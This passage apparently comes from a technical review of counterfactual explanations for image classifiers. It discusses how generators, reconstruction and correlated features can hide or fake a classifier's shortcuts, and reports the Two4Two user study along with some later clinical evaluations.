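In their work on CFKD, Bender and colleagues choose between retrained classifiers by their feedback accuracy, the share of counterfactuals that the teacher accepts as true. This share depends on the generator as well as the classifier. If the generator can't draw watermarks, the feedback accuracy could be close to 100% even for a classifier that relies heavily on them.

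### Features that change together

Generators learn which features occur together, so editing one can change others too. For example, when RoentMod added a different disease, it also enlarged the heart. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) reports that ACE put dark patches on some women's chins when it turned young faces into old ones. The paper attributes the patches to the correlation between beards and age among men, and presents a method that avoids them.

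Whether the patches are an error depends on which network learned the correlation. If only the diffusion model did, the patches are a side effect and the age classifier may not respond to them. If the classifier learned it, the patches reveal a shortcut, and a method that suppresses them hides that shortcut from the auditor. ACE follows the classifier's gradient, so the second explanation is at least as plausible. An auditor could test this by darkening the chins in unedited photographs of women and checking whether the classifier's output moves towards "old".

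Auditors first need to know what changed, and a separate network can measure this. Bender and colleagues used one that scores 40 facial attributes. If Δ is the list of differences between its scores for the original and the counterfactual, then

sparsity = 1 − average |Δ| / largest |Δ|

where the average leaves out the largest entry. A sparsity of 1 means that only one attribute changed. On ordinary smiles, the four methods scored between 0.71 and 0.79, so the other 39 attributes changed by 21% to 29% as much as the main one, on average. A flip in such an image can't be credited to the main attribute without a further test.

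The network used to measure what changed in a counterfactual image can also be wrong. Cohen and colleagues imagine a classifier that recognises cows only by whether there is a beach, and a second that recognises beaches only by whether there is a cow. A counterfactual for the first removes the beach, but the second's output doesn't change because the cow is still there, so the auditor wrongly concludes that beaches don't matter to the first. Cohen and colleagues suggest using several classifiers of the same concept, trained on different datasets, and having experts look at the images.

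Their method did track a known change in reliance on the background. They tested classifiers that tell waterbirds from landbirds, trained on pictures in which the background usually matched the bird. When counterfactuals lowered an ordinary classifier's waterbird score, the score of a separate water detector fell by 0.35 for each unit drop in the waterbird score. After training with GroupDRO, which concentrates on the groups of images a classifier handles worst, the figure was 0.25. The AUROC on images where the usual pairing of bird and background was reversed rose from 0.69 to 0.92.

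Integrated Gradients offers another way to discount irrelevant changes. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) warns that subtracting a counterfactual from the original picks up stray differences across the whole image, and recommends using the counterfactual as the baseline for an attribution map instead. For example, the toy image with o = 1 and t = 1 might have a counterfactual with o = t = 0.25 and a darker sky. Subtraction shows all three changes. Integrated Gradients gives 0.25 each to the object and the tag, and 0 to the sky because the score doesn't depend on it. In a real network, the irrelevant pixels would rarely get exactly 0.

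### Features the generator cannot draw

Some generators can edit only a fixed list of features. Cooke and colleagues point out that PRISM, which edits chest X-rays, is limited to findings documented in CheXpert, a labelled X-ray collection. PRISM could not show that a classifier relies on a hospital's metal token, because a token is not a medical finding.

Other generators could draw the feature in principle but rarely do. In the images of squares, the right answer depended on the brightness of a small square, but the classifier had learned to use the brightness of the background. Bender and colleagues scored each method by how often the background dominated its counterfactuals, with 100% meaning as often as they calculated it should. SCE scored 103.9%, ACE 36.7%, FastDiME 7.4% and DiME 0%. DiME still flipped 31.9% of the predictions, so a method can produce successful counterfactuals that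 don't show the main shortcut.

Better optimisation may not help if the generator has not learned the relevant images. Cohen and colleagues say their generator for the bird pictures had difficulty changing features, probably because it had learned from a very broad collection of photographs. The dry run that Zhou and colleagues recommend for attribution maps would also help here. If the counterfactuals for a classifier that must use a faint tag never change the tag, the absence of tags from the real audit's counterfactuals is not evidence that the audited classifier ignores them.

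### Changes caused by reconstruction

Many generators compress and reconstruct the original image before editing it, and the classifier may score the reconstruction differently from the original. Suppose the original scores 0.80, the reconstruction 0.60 and the counterfactual 0.45. The total drop is 0.35, but the edit accounts for only 0.15 of it. Cohen and colleagues therefore measure all changes from the reconstruction rather than from the original.

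Comparing scores is not always enough. Suppose the generator has never learned to draw tags, so its reconstructions of the toy images leave them out:

| Original | Score | Reconstruction | Score | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o = 0.4, t = 1 | 1 | o = 0.4, t = 0 | 0.4 | not needed, since the prediction has already flipped |
| o = 1, t = 1 | 1 | o = 1, t = 0 | 1 | o just below 0.5, t = 0 |

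In the first row, the control catches the problem, and the missing tag reveals the shortcut. In the second row, the reconstruction passes because the score doesn't change. The search then weakens the object until the prediction flips, which makes it look as if the classifier relies on the object alone. The auditor therefore has to compare the original and reconstructed images themselves, as well as their scores.

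*Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* uses a different control, a random change made to the image without a generator. The experiment trained classifiers to detect fluid around the lungs, with ten levels of association between the fluid and the view from which the X-ray was taken. It compared their predictions on the original images, on counterfactuals with a different view, and on the randomly changed images. This control shows whether a classifier is easily disturbed in general, but not whether it responds to traces left by the generator, so a careful audit also needs a plain reconstruction.

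### One edit among several

When several edits would each flip the prediction, a minimal counterfactual may show only one of them. For example, the counterfactual for the blank toy image (o = 0, t = 0) may add only a tag, even though adding the object would also flip the prediction.

The obvious remedy is to run the search again from a different random start. Bender and colleagues tested how well this works by making two counterfactuals for each image and comparing the lists of changes Δ₁ and Δ₂:

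diversity = 1 − cos(Δ₁, Δ₂)

This score is 0 if both counterfactuals change the same things in the same proportions and 1 if their changes are unrelated. On ordinary smiles, ACE scored 0.19, FastDiME 0.39 and DiME 0.42. On the tagged faces, none of the three scored above 0.02, so a second run gave almost exactly the same edit as the first.

SCE scored 0.73 and 0.31 because it locks the direction of its first edit and must then find a different one. After adding a tag to the blank toy image, it could not use the tag again and would have to add the object. For one smiling face, it first covered the smile with heavy make-up, then left the smile alone and outlined the face in black. It changed the "blond" prediction either by recolouring the hair or by altering features associated with the person's sex, which exposed a shortcut. Even SCE usually found only one or two distinct counterfactuals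 per image, so an auditor should combine results from many images before treating the list of features as complete.

### One black box explained with another

Kelly and colleagues object more generally to counterfactuals from generative models. A flipped prediction could reflect the classifier's decision boundary, the generator's assumptions about what images look like, or quirks of the search, and the picture alone isn't enough to tell which. They add that a highly realistic image may make this worse by hiding the specific evidence the classifier used.

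The generator influences which edits the auditor sees and what else changes along with the intended feature. This is a good objection to inferring what a classifier relies on from a single image. It is less damaging to an audit with controls, because the classifier still produces the final score, however the image was made. A reconstruction control, an independent measuring network and a set of diverse counterfactuals each reduce part of the generator's influence.

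Restricting the edit to one region rules out stray changes elsewhere as the cause of the changed prediction, provided the software copies every pixel outside that region from the original. Several features may still change inside the region, and the method can't test for reliance on lighting or blur.

Kelly and colleagues' method edits only a restricted region of the scan, using brightness values from real diseased scans. This avoids a generator, but the tool that picks the important pixels covers the others with a fixed value, typically zero, so the classifier's response to that value affects the result, as it does in LIME. An adversarial edit could also be mistaken for a success, so it would be useful to run the edited scans through an independently trained copy of the classifier.

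Another answer is to let the classifier determine what counts as plausible. *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* (2023) presents a generator, ECCCo, whose counterfactuals look plausible only if the classifier has learned realistic patterns. An implausible counterfactual is then evidence about the classifier rather than a fault of the generator. The drawback is that an auditor may be unable to identify anything in such an image. The paper also lists the scope of its tests as a limit on how far its results generalise.

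Real image pairs avoid the problem. The researchers who photographed moles with and without pen marks used no generator, so one could not have caused the result. But few features are as easy to add as ink. More often, an auditor can search a collection for unedited photographs that resemble a counterfactual, as Augustin and colleagues did with waffles, although these photographs will differ from one another in many ways.

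### The Two4Two study

Even a well-made counterfactual is useful only if people can learn something from it. In *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) tested whether counterfactuals help people identify what a classifier relies on, compared with looking at its predictions.

They built Two4Two, a generator of synthetic images. Each image shows one of two abstract animals, Peeky or Stretchy, made of four blocks for the spine and four for the legs. One pair of legs is always extended. The other pair sits further in on Peeky and further out on Stretchy. This pair's position runs from 0 to 1, with Peekies at 0.52 or below and Stretchies at 0.48 or above, so positions between 0.48 and 0.52 don't distinguish the two animals. The animal's colour, block shape and posture can also vary, as can the background.

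Sixt and colleagues planted two biases, one in colour and one in block shape. In the ambiguous range, Stretchies were more often red and Peekies more often blue, so colour could help the classifier tell them apart. The blocks were mostly cubic on clear Peekies and mostly round on clear Stretchies, but their shape was random in the ambiguous range, so it gave the classifier no information that the legs didn't already provide. Background and posture were unrelated to the type of animal.

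The classifier was 96.7% accurate. Because the researchers controlled the generator, they could change one attribute, keep the rest identical and run the classifier on both images. They recorded how often the prediction flipped and how far the logit (the score before the network converts it to a value between 0 and 1) moved. They also fitted a straight line relating the change in each attribute to the change in the logit. R² is the share of variation in the logit that this line explains.

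| Attribute changed | Predictions flipped | Median change in logit | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | 41.7% | 2.49 | 0.93 |
| Animal's colour | 7.1% | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Block shape | 3.9% | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Bending | 3.6% | 0.61 | 0.00 |
| Rotation (yaw) | 3.5% | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| Background | 2.6% | 0.52 | 0.01 |

The study treats legs, colour and shape as relevant and background and posture as irrelevant. That division depends on R², because block shape hardly differs from bending if only prediction flips are considered. Changing the background sometimes flips a prediction, but not in a consistent direction, so nobody could state a rule such as "a bluer background means Stretchy". The classifier still relies slightly on the background under the definition of reliance used here.

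### What people found

The researchers first ran a study with 50 people to check that the task was hard enough. Participants saw 50 images in a five-column grid, sorted by the classifier's output from "very certain" of one animal to "very certain" of the other. Of the 43 participants whose answers the researchers kept, 86% recognised that leg position mattered, but only 49% recognised that colour did.

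The main study randomly assigned 240 new people to one of three conditions. One group saw the same kind of sorted grid. Another saw counterfactuals from an invertible network, with each row showing one animal as its score moved from one class to the other. The third saw automatically discovered concepts, shown as rows of example images with highlighted regions.

The participants held academic degrees but were unfamiliar with these animals. They watched three short training videos, passed comprehension tests and earned a bonus for each correct answer. They then marked each of five attributes as relevant or irrelevant to the classifier and explained why. Sixt and colleagues chose this task partly because people in their pilot studies called a model fit for use even when they knew it was biased. This result is a reason for caution about studies that ask whether people would recommend a classifier,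 as Adebayo and colleagues' did.

| Correct answers | Sorted grid (71 people) | Counterfactuals (62 people) | Concepts (59 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All attributes | 80.8% | 84.5% | 32.2% |
| Leg position | 85.9% | 100% | 45.8% |
| Colour | 59.2% | 82.3% | 32.2% |
| Background | 95.8% | 79.0% | 18.6% |
| Block shape | 93.0% | 90.3% | 32.2% |
| Posture | 70.4% | 71.0% | 32.2% |

The overall difference between counterfactuals and the grid was not significant (p = 0.44). It was also smaller than the difference between the two groups who saw the grid, since the group in the first study scored 73.4%. People who saw concepts scored much lower than those who saw the grid, and below the 50% expected from guessing. They often expected a relevant feature to be highlighted completely and in every image. A highlighted animal could also mean that its colour, shape or posture was relevant.

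Counterfactuals did significantly better than the grid on legs and colour and significantly worse on background. Sixt and colleagues had not planned these comparisons, but they corrected for the number of tests. The results may also slightly overstate how well the counterfactuals worked. From each group of 80 people, the researchers dropped those whose written answers were copied or showed a serious misunderstanding. They dropped 18 from the counterfactual group and 9 from the grid group, so the table may leave out people whom the counterfactuals confused.

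The written answers help explain the improvement on colour. Many people looked for a rule without exceptions, and most of them missed the colour bias because some Stretchies and some Peekies were blue. A row of counterfactuals shows the same animal changing colour as the score changes, so the tendency is easier to see.

They also explain the errors about the background. Twenty-nine people in the counterfactual group saw no change in it and called it irrelevant. Another 21 noticed a change, but nine of them thought it too slight to matter. The other 12 concluded that the background was relevant.

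Sixt and colleagues confirmed that the change was real by training a separate network on unbiased images to measure each attribute, then running it on the counterfactuals. On scales from 0 to 1, leg position changed by 0.66 on average, block shape by 0.62, colour by 0.44 and background by 0.045. Shape changed more than colour, yet changing colour alone flipped nearly twice as many predictions as changing shape alone. Measuring how much each feature changed, even accurately, is therefore not enough to rank features by how much the classifier relies on them.

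### Why an exact inverse did not prevent this

The study used an invertible network, which should have been the safest choice because it needs no second black-box model and reconstructs images without error.

But an exact inverse does not guarantee that only relevant attributes change. Suppose an image has object evidence o and background brightness b, and an invertible network computes

z₁ = o
z₂ = b + 0.1·o

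Let the score be z₁. Changing b alone has no effect on the score, so the classifier doesn't rely on the background at all. To raise the score by 0.5, the method adds 0.5 to z₁ and keeps z₂ fixed. Running the network backwards then gives

o′ = o + 0.5
b′ = z₂ − 0.1·o′ = b − 0.05

The edit darkens the background because it holds the network's internal feature z₂ fixed, and z₂ mixes background with object. The edit is the smallest possible when measured in the network's features, but these may not match the properties that people name.

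Measurements from the study are consistent with this explanation. When Sixt and colleagues changed only the background, the network's features moved at an average angle of 89.7 degrees to the classifier's weights. A move at exactly 90 degrees would not change the score. The angle for leg position was 79.9 degrees. So a step along the weights did not correspond to any single attribute, even the most important one. Some of the background shift may also reflect the classifier's slight, inconsistent response to the background.

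### Later comparisons

Most recent studies have not tested whether explanations help people find a model's faults. In a study of *CausalX-Net*, a 2025 system that outlines brain tumours, three neuroradiologists rated maps based on counterfactuals above Grad-CAM for interpretability and clinical usefulness. When the counterfactuals removed one kind of MRI scan from the input, the predicted region of active tumour disappeared in 25 of 30 cases. Three people's ratings are weak evidence, and the study did not test whether the maps helped them find a fault in the system.

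*Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, also from 2025, measured the performance of clinicians who used software to recognise genetic syndromes from faces. Those who also saw explanations improved no more than those who saw only the software's predictions. The explanations included saliency maps, but the result is not direct evidence about counterfactuals. The paper contrasts this result with an earlier experiment on diagnosing pneumonia, in which counterfactuals were significantly more useful than saliency maps, but describes that task as considerably simpler.

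Researchers also commonly judge counterfactual images by their realism. In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, a study of counterfactual retinal images, seven ophthalmologists and four AI researchers tried to pick out the generated image from a set of three. This kind of test can show that a counterfactual looks real, but a realistic image may still change the wrong feature.

The CFKD experiments compared counterfactuals with other explanations more directly, but they measured how well each helped repair a classifier rather than what people can learn from the images. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* found a moderate or high risk of bias in the vast majority of the studies it assessed, and too little evaluation by clinicians.

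These results neither confirm nor overturn Sixt and colleagues' finding, because none of the studies tested whether people could identify what a classifier relied on. The comparison condition also matters, because counterfactuals could be better than saliency maps but no better than a well-organised grid of predictions, and an experiment without the grid would not reveal this.
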